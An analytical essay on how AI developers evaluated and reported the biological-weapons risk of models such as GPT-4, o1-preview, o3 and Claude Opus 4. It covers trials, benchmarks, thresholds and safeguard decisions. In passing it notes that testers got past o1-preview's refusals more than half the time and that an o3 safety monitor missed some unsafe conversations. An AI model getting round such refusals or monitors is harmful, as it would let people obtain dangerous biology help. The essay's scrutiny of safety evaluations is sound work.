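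Vaccaro and colleagues later turned this reasoning into recommendations. They want studies to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and to report p-values both with and without correction, because strict corrections "can hide real risks". When a result is not significant, they recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers first decide how large a gain would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. If OpenAI had set that threshold at one point out of ten, its result for experts would almost certainly have failed the test, because the measured gain of 0.88 is too close to one point for a group of 25 to rule out a gain that large.

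A much higher limit would have made GPT-4 look safe. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect worth worrying about, and their table puts the improvement in OpenAI's study at a factor of only 1.15. But no model could produce a fivefold improvement on a ten-point scale if people without it averaged more than two points. Whether a model looks safe can therefore depend on the limit, which researchers have to fit to the scale they use.

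On this evidence, GPT-4 without its refusals probably gave experts some help in finding and organizing information, but the study was too small to establish how much. OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" made the result sound more certain and more reassuring than it was. Giving students a restricted model also tended to make the risk look smaller. But the one-sided tests and the unrestricted model for experts made the study more likely to detect uplift, so the study as a whole looks less like an effort to find a low risk than its summary does.

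### What readers were told

Most news reports followed the summary, and some went beyond it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* kept the words "at most" and quoted the company's caution that the finding was a starting point. Quartz reported that, according to early research, GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, called the additional risk "negligible" and the model "no more risky than online search". OpenAI had not made the claims in Quartz or the newsletter. Its data pointed towards some added help from GPT-4, and it had said that it didn't know how much would be dangerous.

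Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* mocked OpenAI's reassurance. A Semafor roundup, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), relayed Gizmodo's suggestion that the company wanted to ease concerns because it was "facing pressure from policymakers". That motive is plausible, but neither outlet offered evidence that it had affected the analysis.

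The Verge's *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* was one of the few news reports to mention footnote C. It concluded that the study seemed to understate GPT-4's advantage, but it read the footnote as applying to all participants, which OpenAI had not said. Like Bloomberg, it also incorrectly wrote that everyone in the GPT-4 group had the unrestricted version, which made the test of the students sound tougher than it was.

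Researchers also shortened the result. Peppin and colleagues listed it in their table of early studies as "no statistically significant uplift", without mentioning the correction or the footnote. The table in Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) is about as brief but more exact. Its entry is "not sig. after correction", which shows that the result depended on a statistical choice.

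### RAND's null result

The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, had published a study with a similar purpose earlier in January 2024, and journalists often mentioned the two together. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play terrorists or other malicious groups and plan an attack on paper. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Eight specialists then graded the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale, and RAND combined the two grades into a single viability score.

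The main comparison used 12 of the 15 teams. Eight had the internet and one of two language models, and four had only the internet. The teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

RAND's null result differs from OpenAI's because the average difference was negative, so no correction had obscured a positive finding. But the study was very small. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could detect a change of about one point and would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. As a share of the scale, the upper end is about as large as the gain OpenAI measured among its experts. The tasks and scoring were too different for a direct comparison, but RAND's result does not contradict OpenAI's.

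Who was on a team mattered far more than whether it had a model. The 15 plans scored from 1.25 to 5.24, a range many times larger than the average difference between teams with and without a model. The top plan came from an extra team with extensive experience with language models, but RAND attributed its success mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. Its first place is uncertain, because four experts scored it instead of eight, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

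RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was "beyond the capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. Besides testing for statistical significance, its researchers read the chat logs and found no critical information that had given the teams with a model a real advantage. No team produced a satisfactory plan. But one of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet, and RAND did not test a model without safeguards. The results are therefore better evidence about the products sold in 2023 than about what the underlying models could do.

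The report ends more cautiously than it begins, with the statement that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". According to Walsh, RAND nevertheless announced that large language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might overstate the results of a study of planning alone, and he had the same reservation about OpenAI's summary.

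RAND had no chatbot to sell, yet it also drew a firmer conclusion than its study of a dozen teams could support. OpenAI's summary is therefore poor evidence that commercial interest distorted the company's judgement. Walsh still thinks a perceived conflict of interest will remain when AI companies pay for studies of their own models. He concedes that independent researchers may not get the access to unrestricted versions that OpenAI's experts had.

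RAND's conclusion applied only to the models of its time. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about later models. Independent researchers have since run larger human trials, and reports on some small trials have described their limits more plainly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, describes its study as a pilot that lacked the power to produce statistically significant results.

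### OpenAI's next trial

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o later in 2024, it fixed one of the main weaknesses of the GPT-4 study by giving some novices, as well as some experts, a version of the model without refusals. It randomly assigned each expert and novice to use the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or the version without refusals. The questions covered the same five stages. OpenAI presented the results as pass rates in a chart, which gave readers less to check than the GPT-4 study had.

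OpenAI later reused the five stages in a test without human participants. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that OpenAI released for anyone to download, presents the stages as a set of written questions. The model answers them alone, and another OpenAI model grades the answers. This kind of test can fit into a short release schedule, but it cannot measure uplift because it has no comparison group using only the internet.

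## OpenAI's "medium" rating for o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. In the system card published that day, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview Medium for biological risk, one level above GPT-4o. A worse result would have delayed the launch, unlike in the GPT-4 study.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined the levels then in force. A Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to experts who wanted to create a known threat. A High model either gave such assistance to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, so that they could create a threat, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

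OpenAI could launch a Medium model without adding any safeguards. For a High model, it had promised to delay the release until safeguards reduced the remaining risk to Medium, and to tighten its security against theft. Offering the model only to trusted users might have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI could also have argued that o1-preview's existing refusals were sufficient, but that would have been hard to defend. Testers who used automated methods to get past the refusals across a range of subjects succeeded more than half the time.

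### Help for experts but not for novices

OpenAI had good evidence that the model could help experts. It asked 44 biologists to compare written answers from several models with answers by human experts who had used the internet. Each human answer was one of the three best from an earlier study. The biologists preferred o1-preview's answers for accuracy 72% of the time. Those answers came from a research version without safety training, which six other experts used for a week. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone.

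OpenAI had much less evidence about novices. It wrote that the model does not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It reported no trial in which novices used o1-preview, although it had run such trials with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It was still developing a laboratory evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory and used multiple-choice tests as an "early indicator" in the meantime. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* still listed laboratory studies with novices among the research the company was investing in.

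The claim also doesn't quite address the framework's criterion, under which a model reaches High if it gives novices enough help. A model can do that without replacing their hands-on work. OpenAI's own comparison gave some reason for concern, because the biologists judged o1-preview's procedures easier to carry out in a laboratory than the experts' 74% of the time. However, the biologists were not novices, and they judged the procedures only on paper.

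OpenAI reported no test of whether o1-preview could help an expert develop a new threat, which was the other way to reach High. It added such a test in December, when outside specialists tried 34 scenarios of this kind with the full o1 model and rated none of them High.

### Three multiple-choice tests

Luca Righetti, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a critique of the rating that autumn in a personal capacity. His employer had funded two of the three tests he examined. For each test, he asked whether it was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and whether the model clearly failed it. Both must be true for a test to rule out the possibility that the model could help a novice in this way.

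| Test | o1-preview's score | Experts' score | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did the model clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | About 79% | Yes | No |
| Tacit knowledge | 69% | 57% (median), 80% (consensus) | Unclear | No |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39% | 60% | No | Yes |

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, each about a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake. The model picks the correction from a list, which is easier than working out what went wrong at the bench, so a clear failure would have been reassuring. OpenAI's chart showed scores of 74.5% for the research version and 73.1% for a near-final version of the product, and the text added that the final model scored 81%. OpenAI did not mention that human experts using the internet had scored about 79% when the benchmark's creators tested them.

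Two percentage points on 108 questions is about two questions, so the final model and the experts were effectively level. Even the near-final version was close enough to the experts that chance could explain the difference. The late improvement also matters for the other two tests, because OpenAI gave no final scores for them. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI called the final model's gains "slight", but the gain on ProtocolQA was eight points, half the near-final version's lead over GPT-4o.

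The tacit-knowledge test covers practical details that people normally learn from colleagues or from their own failed experiments. OpenAI created it with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had worked on the GPT-4 study. OpenAI has not published the questions, so outsiders can't tell whether doing well on the test is easier than helping a novice. The research version of o1-preview scored 69.1%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. OpenAI called this improvement "non-trivial", while Righetti thought it looked trivial. If OpenAI's wording was misleading, it made the new model sound more dangerous.

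OpenAI gave no human score for this test, so readers could not tell whether 69.1% was a pass or a failure. Righetti suspected the score might already match that of experts, since difficult question sets often contain errors that make a perfect score unattainable. In MMLU, a widely used benchmark, 57% of the virology questions contained errors.

OpenAI published the missing figures three months later in the system card for the full o1 model. OpenAI (2024) reported that the median expert scored 57% and the experts' consensus scored 80%, and that every model it tested, including o1-preview, beat the median. In 2025 it replaced the median with a higher threshold, the 80th-percentile score among PhD-level experts, which was 63%. The research version of o1-preview had therefore outscored at least four in five of the experts, as had GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Low.

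This comparison depends on the questions having stayed the same, which they very probably did. OpenAI described the test in almost identical words in every system card from o1-preview's to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and the December comparison included o1-preview by name. But nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the questions stayed the same, because they are secret and OpenAI has not said how many there are.

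OpenAI repeatedly pointed out that no model had beaten the expert consensus, but falling short of a group of experts does not show that a model is unable to help a beginner. A novice would benefit from an adviser who is only as good as one competent specialist. There is a case for using the consensus score, since the model's score was itself a kind of consensus. OpenAI asked each question 32 times and marked the most common answer, but a novice can also ask a question 32 times.

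Cloning Scenarios is the only one of the three tests that o1-preview clearly failed. Its 33 questions are about experiments that copy and join pieces of DNA. The research version answered 13 correctly, or 39.4%, about halfway between the 20% expected from guessing and the experts' 60%. With so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 56%, still below the experts' score.

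But this test is probably harder than much of what a novice would need to do. Experts took 10 to 60 minutes on each question and needed specialist software. FutureHouse, a research organization, built the test to find out whether models can assist professional biologists. Some biological threats also involve no cloning.

Better elicitation might also have raised the score. The experts could break a problem into steps and use their software, while o1-preview had to answer in one go without it. Righetti thought this might explain part of the gap, but the only direct evidence he found suggested otherwise. When the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, gave o1-preview and other models similar tools, the models improved on a different biology task but showed no clear gain on cloning.

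All three tests measure what the model can do alone, which may be a poor guide to what a person can do with it. Righetti read OpenAI's charts as showing that novices in the GPT-4o trial passed 20–30% of the questions with the internet and 50–70% with the model's help. Yet GPT-4o alone scored close to zero on what seem to be the same questions in the o1-preview card. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading in between. If it didn't, a model can score low alone and still help novices a lot.

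### Was Medium the right rating?

Righetti did not conclude that o1-preview was High. He wrote that he couldn't tell, and he doubted that OpenAI could either.

Later evidence mostly supports the rating. For the December card, OpenAI turned the same 108 ProtocolQA questions into a harder test in which the model had to write its own answers, and recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience for comparison. Without options to choose from, both o1 and o1-preview scored below the median scientist's 42%, so the multiple-choice format had evidently made o1-preview look more capable than it was. On BioLP-bench, a similar written test by an outside researcher, o1-preview scored 36% and the average expert 38.4%, a gap too small to call a clear failure.

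OpenAI also made some cautious choices. It tested a version without safety training and published the results. It gave the finished product the same Medium rating as that version, "to err on the side of caution", although it could have argued that refusals reduced the risk. It also published the 81% score, which weakened its case and which it could have left out. Righetti said he respected the company's testers for publishing so much, and that his analysis would have been impossible otherwise. Other developers published far less about their methods, which protected them from this kind of criticism.

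These points support the rating more than they support OpenAI's reasoning for it. In September, OpenAI did not yet have the written version of ProtocolQA, and none of its three multiple-choice tests could support its claim that the model does not enable novices. By December, OpenAI described its evaluations as "a lower bound for potential risks", yet it repeated the sentence about hands-on skills word for word. It could have written that it had seen no evidence of meaningful help for novices and had not yet run the study that would show such help.

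OpenAI could also have published a forecast for o1-preview, but it did not. Anthropic had found that its Claude 3 model did not reach any of the company's warning levels, but estimated a 30% chance that the model would reach at least one within three months as people learned to use it better. A similar estimate from OpenAI would have been useful because its framework applied to models "forecasted to reach" High as well as those already there.

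The evidence that release pressure affected the rating is circumstantial. OpenAI launched the model before the laboratory evaluation was ready, and it ran most of the published biology tests on near-final versions. METR, the outside evaluator, received o1-preview on September 3 and finished its work on September 9, three days before the launch. It reported that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities in that time, though it was testing how well the model works on its own, not its knowledge of biology. All this is consistent with a rushed schedule, but waiting for the laboratory study would have delayed the launch by at least nine months, and few companies would have accepted that even without a competitor close behind. OpenAI's rules let it launch without the study as long as the rating was Medium, so it could launch without distorting any result if it treated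 the lack of proof as reassuring.

### From "cannot replace" to "on the cusp"

OpenAI kept the Medium rating for the full o1 model in December 2024 and for a smaller model the following month, according to its *o3-mini System Card*. The company's rules did not require new safeguards at that level, but it increased its monitoring for biological misuse because of the rating.

OpenAI changed its wording in February 2025 with deep research, a product that searches the internet and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) also rates it Medium, but warns that several biology tests show the company's models are "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". OpenAI expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". It also dropped the sentence saying that models cannot replace laboratory skills, less than twelve weeks after repeating it for o1.

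The published scores had changed much less than the wording. On the tacit-knowledge test, deep research scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it, compared with 69% for o1-preview. On the written version of ProtocolQA it scored only 28%, still well below the median scientist. Scores improved more on BioLP-bench, where OpenAI's newest models had overtaken the experts, and on the long written questions about biological threats, where models without safety training were becoming too good for the test to be informative. These gains justify more concern, but they don't explain a move from "cannot" to "on the cusp" in under three months. The February statement was probably the more accurate description of both models, and the earlier one too confident.

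OpenAI first released deep research only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and tested it further before offering it more widely. Outside experts who briefly tried the model told the company that the average novice would not be "fully enabled" to create a biological threat. If they were right, the weaker o1-preview was unlikely to have fully enabled novices either, which also supports its Medium rating. But "fully enabled" is a demanding standard, and a model might raise a novice's chances considerably without meeting it.

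OpenAI had dropped the Medium level by the time it released o3 in April 2025, so it only had to decide whether the model had reached High. OpenAI (2025) decided that it had not, and repeated the "on the cusp" warning. This was a closer decision than the one for o1-preview. A version of o3 without refusals and with internet access scored 43% on the written ProtocolQA test, just above the median scientist. OpenAI later revised the score to below the median after doing more to stop the model from finding answers online.

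With o3, OpenAI introduced an automated monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry, which its rules did not yet require. Testers had spent about a thousand hours collecting 309 unsafe conversations, and in a simulation the monitor missed four of them. OpenAI cautioned that this did not show how well the monitor would work against attackers who change their approach after being blocked. A company that only wanted to avoid the burdens of a High rating would have had little reason to build the monitor early. But because o3 was officially below High, OpenAI did not have to justify its protections in a Safeguards Report. That changed three months later, when OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High.

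## Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary ASL-3 safeguards

On May 22, 2025, about five weeks after OpenAI had rated o3 below High, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4, the more capable of the two, was the first Anthropic model to get the ASL-3 safeguards, while Sonnet 4 stayed under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for the two models that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but that it could not rule this out.

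Anthropic then called that threshold CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the launch, staff could keep a model at ASL-2 only by showing that it was far enough below the threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This rule would have required a developer as unsure as OpenAI was about o3 to apply the stronger safeguards.

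### The written trial

Anthropic's most direct evidence about novices came from its written trial, which compared people who had only the internet with people who also had an unrestricted Claude. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic. The company hired participants through two contractors and put eight to ten in each group. The groups with Claude could also use its research tool and extended reasoning mode. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the participants' written plans.

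The internet group scored 25% on average (± 13%), compared with 42% (± 11%) for people with Sonnet 4 and 63% (± 13%) for people with Opus 4. Anthropic reports this as an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year, had an uplift of 1.53 times after Deloitte updated its grading.

Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical error. Anthropic later added that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer such errors than people with only the internet.

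Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would create "significant additional risk", and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's result was below the company's own level of concern, so the trial would have supported releasing the model under ASL-2 if Anthropic had applied the cut-off mechanically. Instead, Anthropic wrote that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

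The statistics support that judgement. Anthropic does not explain what its ± figures measure, which matters a lot in groups this small. Suppose each group had nine people. If the figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 4.1 times. If they are already 95% confidence intervals, it runs from about 1.6 to 4.9 times. If they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average, the interval has no upper limit, because the internet group's true average could be close to zero. All three ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not show that Opus 4's uplift was acceptable.

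The result also depended heavily on the scores of the few people in the internet group, who did not use Claude. If they had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been about 2.9 times, above the acceptable range, even with no change in the Opus 4 group's plans.

### Five times 25%

The upper cut-off is harder to make sense of. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether a cut-off of five times a 25% baseline meant that people with the model had to score 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift is four times, so even if every participant had written a perfect plan, the result would have fallen short of "significant additional risk". A model could reach the cut-off if the grading allows scores above 100%, but Anthropic does not give the range of possible scores.

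Anthropic offers an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. The natural meaning is the difference between the two groups' scores. Opus 4's raw uplift would then be 0.38, and the group with the model would have to score 105% to reach 0.8. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may instead have divided the difference by the score of the group with the model. That is a good guess, because the formula gives exactly 0.8 when the uplift is fivefold, but it makes the alternative equivalent to the fivefold cut-off. Opus 4's raw uplift would be 0.60, and even a perfect score would give only 0.75. Anthropic may also have meant a score of 80% for the group with the model, which is the only one of these three meanings that makes the cut-off reachable if scores stop at 100%.

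The problem probably arose when Anthropic applied a threshold for real-world risk to a written trial. The company says the figures came from its analysis of the threat, and that it used "a similar uplift threshold" for the trial. A fivefold increase is quite possible in the real world, where an untrained person's chance of making a weapon is presumably tiny, but impossible on a test where people already score 25% without help, because five times that is 125%. The fivefold effect suggested by Vaccaro and colleagues has the same problem on OpenAI's ten-point scale.

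Anthropic describes its choice as conservative, since success on paper is much easier than success in a laboratory. The task was conservative in that sense, but the choice also made the cut-off more lenient, because the high baseline left little room for improvement. Even the lower cut-off was fairly generous, since at a 25% baseline the group with Claude could average 70% before the uplift exceeded the acceptable range.

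An unreachable cut-off makes a model look safer than the data justify, because no result can count as dangerous. This did little harm in Opus 4's case, since Anthropic's policy required the company to rule the danger out, and only the lower cut-off mattered for that.

Anthropic says some of its thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, and that it shares the full assessment with its outside testers. Ho and Berg accept that secrecy may be justified for the grading criteria, but argue that publishing the range of possible scores would hardly help an attacker. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published clear cut-offs for any of their individual tests, so readers cannot check those companies' arithmetic as they can Anthropic's.

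### The other tests

The trial was one of several tests for the ASL-3 threshold. The table compares the two models on the tests most relevant to the decision, among those with published cut-offs. In the virology tests, a model works through a long task using software tools, and both scores are based on five attempts.

| Test | Result that would rule out danger | Result that would indicate danger | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
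|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written acquisition trial | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology test 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology test 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Fewer than 27 of 33 | None given | 17 | 17 |
| SecureBio's virology questions | Below 22.1% | None given | Above 22.1% | Above 22.1% |

On one of the virology tests, Opus 4 scored above the level that Anthropic had set for concluding that a model *is* dangerous. Anthropic wrote only that the results increased its concern. A single automated test doesn't necessarily settle the question, but "not yet determined" is a mild description of the model given that score.

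On the knowledge questions, by contrast, Opus 4 gave better answers than experts with doctorates on only 17 out of 33, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic called this "well below the threshold of concern", though it also considered the hand grading unreliable. The threshold was very demanding, since it represented a novice who, with a model's help, could match or beat experts on more than 80% of the questions. A novice who could do so on half of them would already have had a great deal of help.

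Specialists from Deloitte questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried.

### A decision made in advance

Anthropic applied the new safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though these results gave it several possible reasons not to. The trial had come out in the acceptable range, every participant had failed at least part of it, and the score on weapons knowledge had not improved. Anthropic could have written that it had found no proof of danger, much as OpenAI had reasoned about o1-preview. The safeguards also have drawbacks for a product that competes directly with ChatGPT, since they need extra computing power and sometimes block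 legitimate requests. Anthropic's decision is good evidence that developers do not always choose the reassuring interpretation.

The Claude Opus 4 decision is weaker evidence about how Anthropic interprets a borderline score, because the company had largely decided to use ASL-3 protections before it had the scores. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start learning from their use. The test results could still have required Anthropic to adopt the stricter ASL-4 protections.

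Preparing early also meant that a worrying test result would do much less damage to Anthropic's business. Perrigo reports in the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company says its policy gives it a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, because it would otherwise lose customers when it had to hold a model back. "We really don't want to impact customers," Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said while the company was finishing the safeguards.

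The objection that the safeguards let the release go ahead is correct. Anthropic did not have to choose between caution and a launch, so the case can't show which it would have chosen. If the safeguards had not been finished, its policy would still have allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on risky subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model only if those measures failed.

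A policy that lets companies release a dangerous model once it is protected is reasonable if the protection works. Anthropic installed classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. It also added more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft by non-state attackers. When Anthropic repeated the biology requests from one safety test with these safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. That test used single requests, which are easier to catch than a determined attacker's long conversation. The company said the first version of its safeguards would almost certainly be imperfect.

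### What "precautionary" left open

Anthropic can also be accused of using the word "precautionary" to avoid admitting that the model was dangerous. Kaplan told Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," but said it was close enough that Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution". He did not play down the danger in the interview, saying the company's modeling suggested that a user might be able to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. That is more alarming than anything in the system card's account of the trial.

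A formal finding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold would not have changed the safeguards, because the policy treats a model that staff cannot show is below the threshold the same as one that has crossed it. But it would have made the safeguards harder to remove. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might drop or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. This was still better for the public than an unproven claim of safety, because the safeguards stayed in place while the question was open.

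The lack of a finding mattered more outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that the whole industry would use thresholds set in advance to decide when to act, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. When it rewrote its policy in 2026, it acknowledged that this had not fully worked, because several models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which nobody could say whether they had crossed a threshold. A company can protect its own model without resolving the ambiguity, but competitors and governments have much less reason to act on a risk that has not been ruled out than on a finding that a model is dangerous. GovAI notes that the 2026 policy still commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, now called CB-1 and CB-2, whatever its competitors do.

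### Commitments that changed before the launch

Critics also accused Anthropic of loosening its rules shortly before it had to follow them. One complaint was about ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including its early-warning tests, by the time the company reached ASL-3. In May 2025 the policy described the weapons abilities that would call for ASL-4, such as being able to substantially help a state program with moderate resources, but it did not include the warning tests and left the details of the safeguards to "a future update".

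Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did define the relevant abilities. This answers only part of the complaint, since the original promise covered more than a description of those abilities. But Anthropic made the revision seven months before the launch, so pressure to release Opus 4 probably does not explain it. The gap mattered because Anthropic had to rule out ASL-4 before it could release Opus 4, and it described its work on ASL-4 threats as "still preliminary".

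The timing of the other change is harder to dismiss. On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the list of people ASL-3 security must protect a model from. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now also excluded any insider who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Outsiders don't know how many employees that covers.

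Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and published it with the changes marked. It argued that theft of the model adds little to the risk from amateurs, the group the biological threshold concerns. Its critics answered that a stolen model could spread widely, and that outside hackers often get in through an employee's account. They also suspected that the company had not been meeting the old standard, since it otherwise had little reason to change it. Anthropic did require two people to authorise access to the weights, which limits what one dishonest employee can do. It may have met the old standard all along, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

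This is the clearest public example of Anthropic loosening a standard as a launch date approached. The standard covered security, not biology testing. Loosening it did not make Opus 4 look less capable, and nothing published shows that anyone reinterpreted a test of the model to meet the date. The change still makes the ASL-3 decision a weaker example of a company accepting everything its own rules require.

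### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic's reasoning about Sonnet 4 is less convincing than its reasoning about Opus 4. The company aimed to rule out the need for ASL-3, and it concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to require it.

The written trial gives this conclusion some support. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 times was much closer to Sonnet 3.7's than to Opus 4's, and its group would have had to score 70% instead of 42% to reach the lower cut-off, so the objection that Sonnet 4 fell just below an arbitrary line is wrong on this test. But the trial was small for this purpose too. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 1.2 to 2.7 times and just excludes the cut-off. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the interval for the uplift extends to about 3.3 times and includes the cut-off. The participants also used an earlier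 version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic called the results "initial" and planned more testing, but said it did not expect the new tests to change its decision.

The virology tests are a bigger problem for Anthropic's conclusion. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the range where Anthropic's own rules require "additional evaluation". Anthropic responded that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", meaning the 80% score at which it would conclude that a model is dangerous. That was the wrong threshold, because Anthropic's policy required it to show that Sonnet 4 was safe, which meant scores below 50%.

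Anthropic could not clear Sonnet 4 with SecureBio's questions either. Sonnet 4 scored above the cut-off, which was the average score of expert virologists. Anthropic considered the test too easy to be useful, since Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts and had scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably wrong about this, because the best model they knew of had scored only 43.8%.

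The remaining evidence on Sonnet 4 is mainly how it compares with other models. Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and they did not think its improvements were enough to increase harm. Their judgment carries weight because they could question the model at length. But nobody knows how far above or below the threshold Opus 4 is, so being weaker than Opus 4 does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe. Its similarity to Sonnet 3.7 is reassuring only if Anthropic judged that model correctly.

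Anthropic's wording about Sonnet 4 also varied. In the system card, it wrote that the model "remained below" the thresholds of concern. In its report on the new safeguards, published with the launch, it used almost the same sentence but said the model's improvements "did not approach" them, a stronger claim that doesn't fit the virology scores.

If Anthropic leaned toward a reassuring interpretation anywhere in this launch, it was in clearing Sonnet 4 without the ASL-3 safeguards. Commercial pressure is a possible explanation but not an obvious one. The company had already built the safeguards for Opus 4, so using them on Sonnet 4 would probably have meant higher running costs and more wrongly blocked requests, but no delay. Anthropic may also have sincerely trusted its specialists more than its automated tests. In that case, it should have explained why it cleared the model despite two results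 in the range that called for more evaluation.

### Epoch AI's verdict

Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Nearly all the public benchmarks had become too easy, and written trials leave out manual skill and laboratory access, the obstacles that sceptics consider most important. But the tests covered enough of the process to make the danger plausible, and Anthropic's rule required the safeguards if the company could not exclude the danger.

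They reached this verdict but complained that they had to take most of the results on trust. They suggested putting more trust in tests by outside groups, because developers have an incentive to underreport danger. Anthropic had still given them the most to examine, with ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

Ho and Berg's argument is hard to limit to Opus 4, because if easy benchmarks and written trials cannot rule out the danger for one model, they can do little to rule it out for others of similar ability. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4, but OpenAI had released it without a High rating, and nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's trial.

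Other developers soon adopted similar reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, observed later in 2025 that the leading companies had taken only about three months to stop saying their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have these abilities, and relied on safeguards instead. OpenAI made the change in July, with ChatGPT agent.

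## OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

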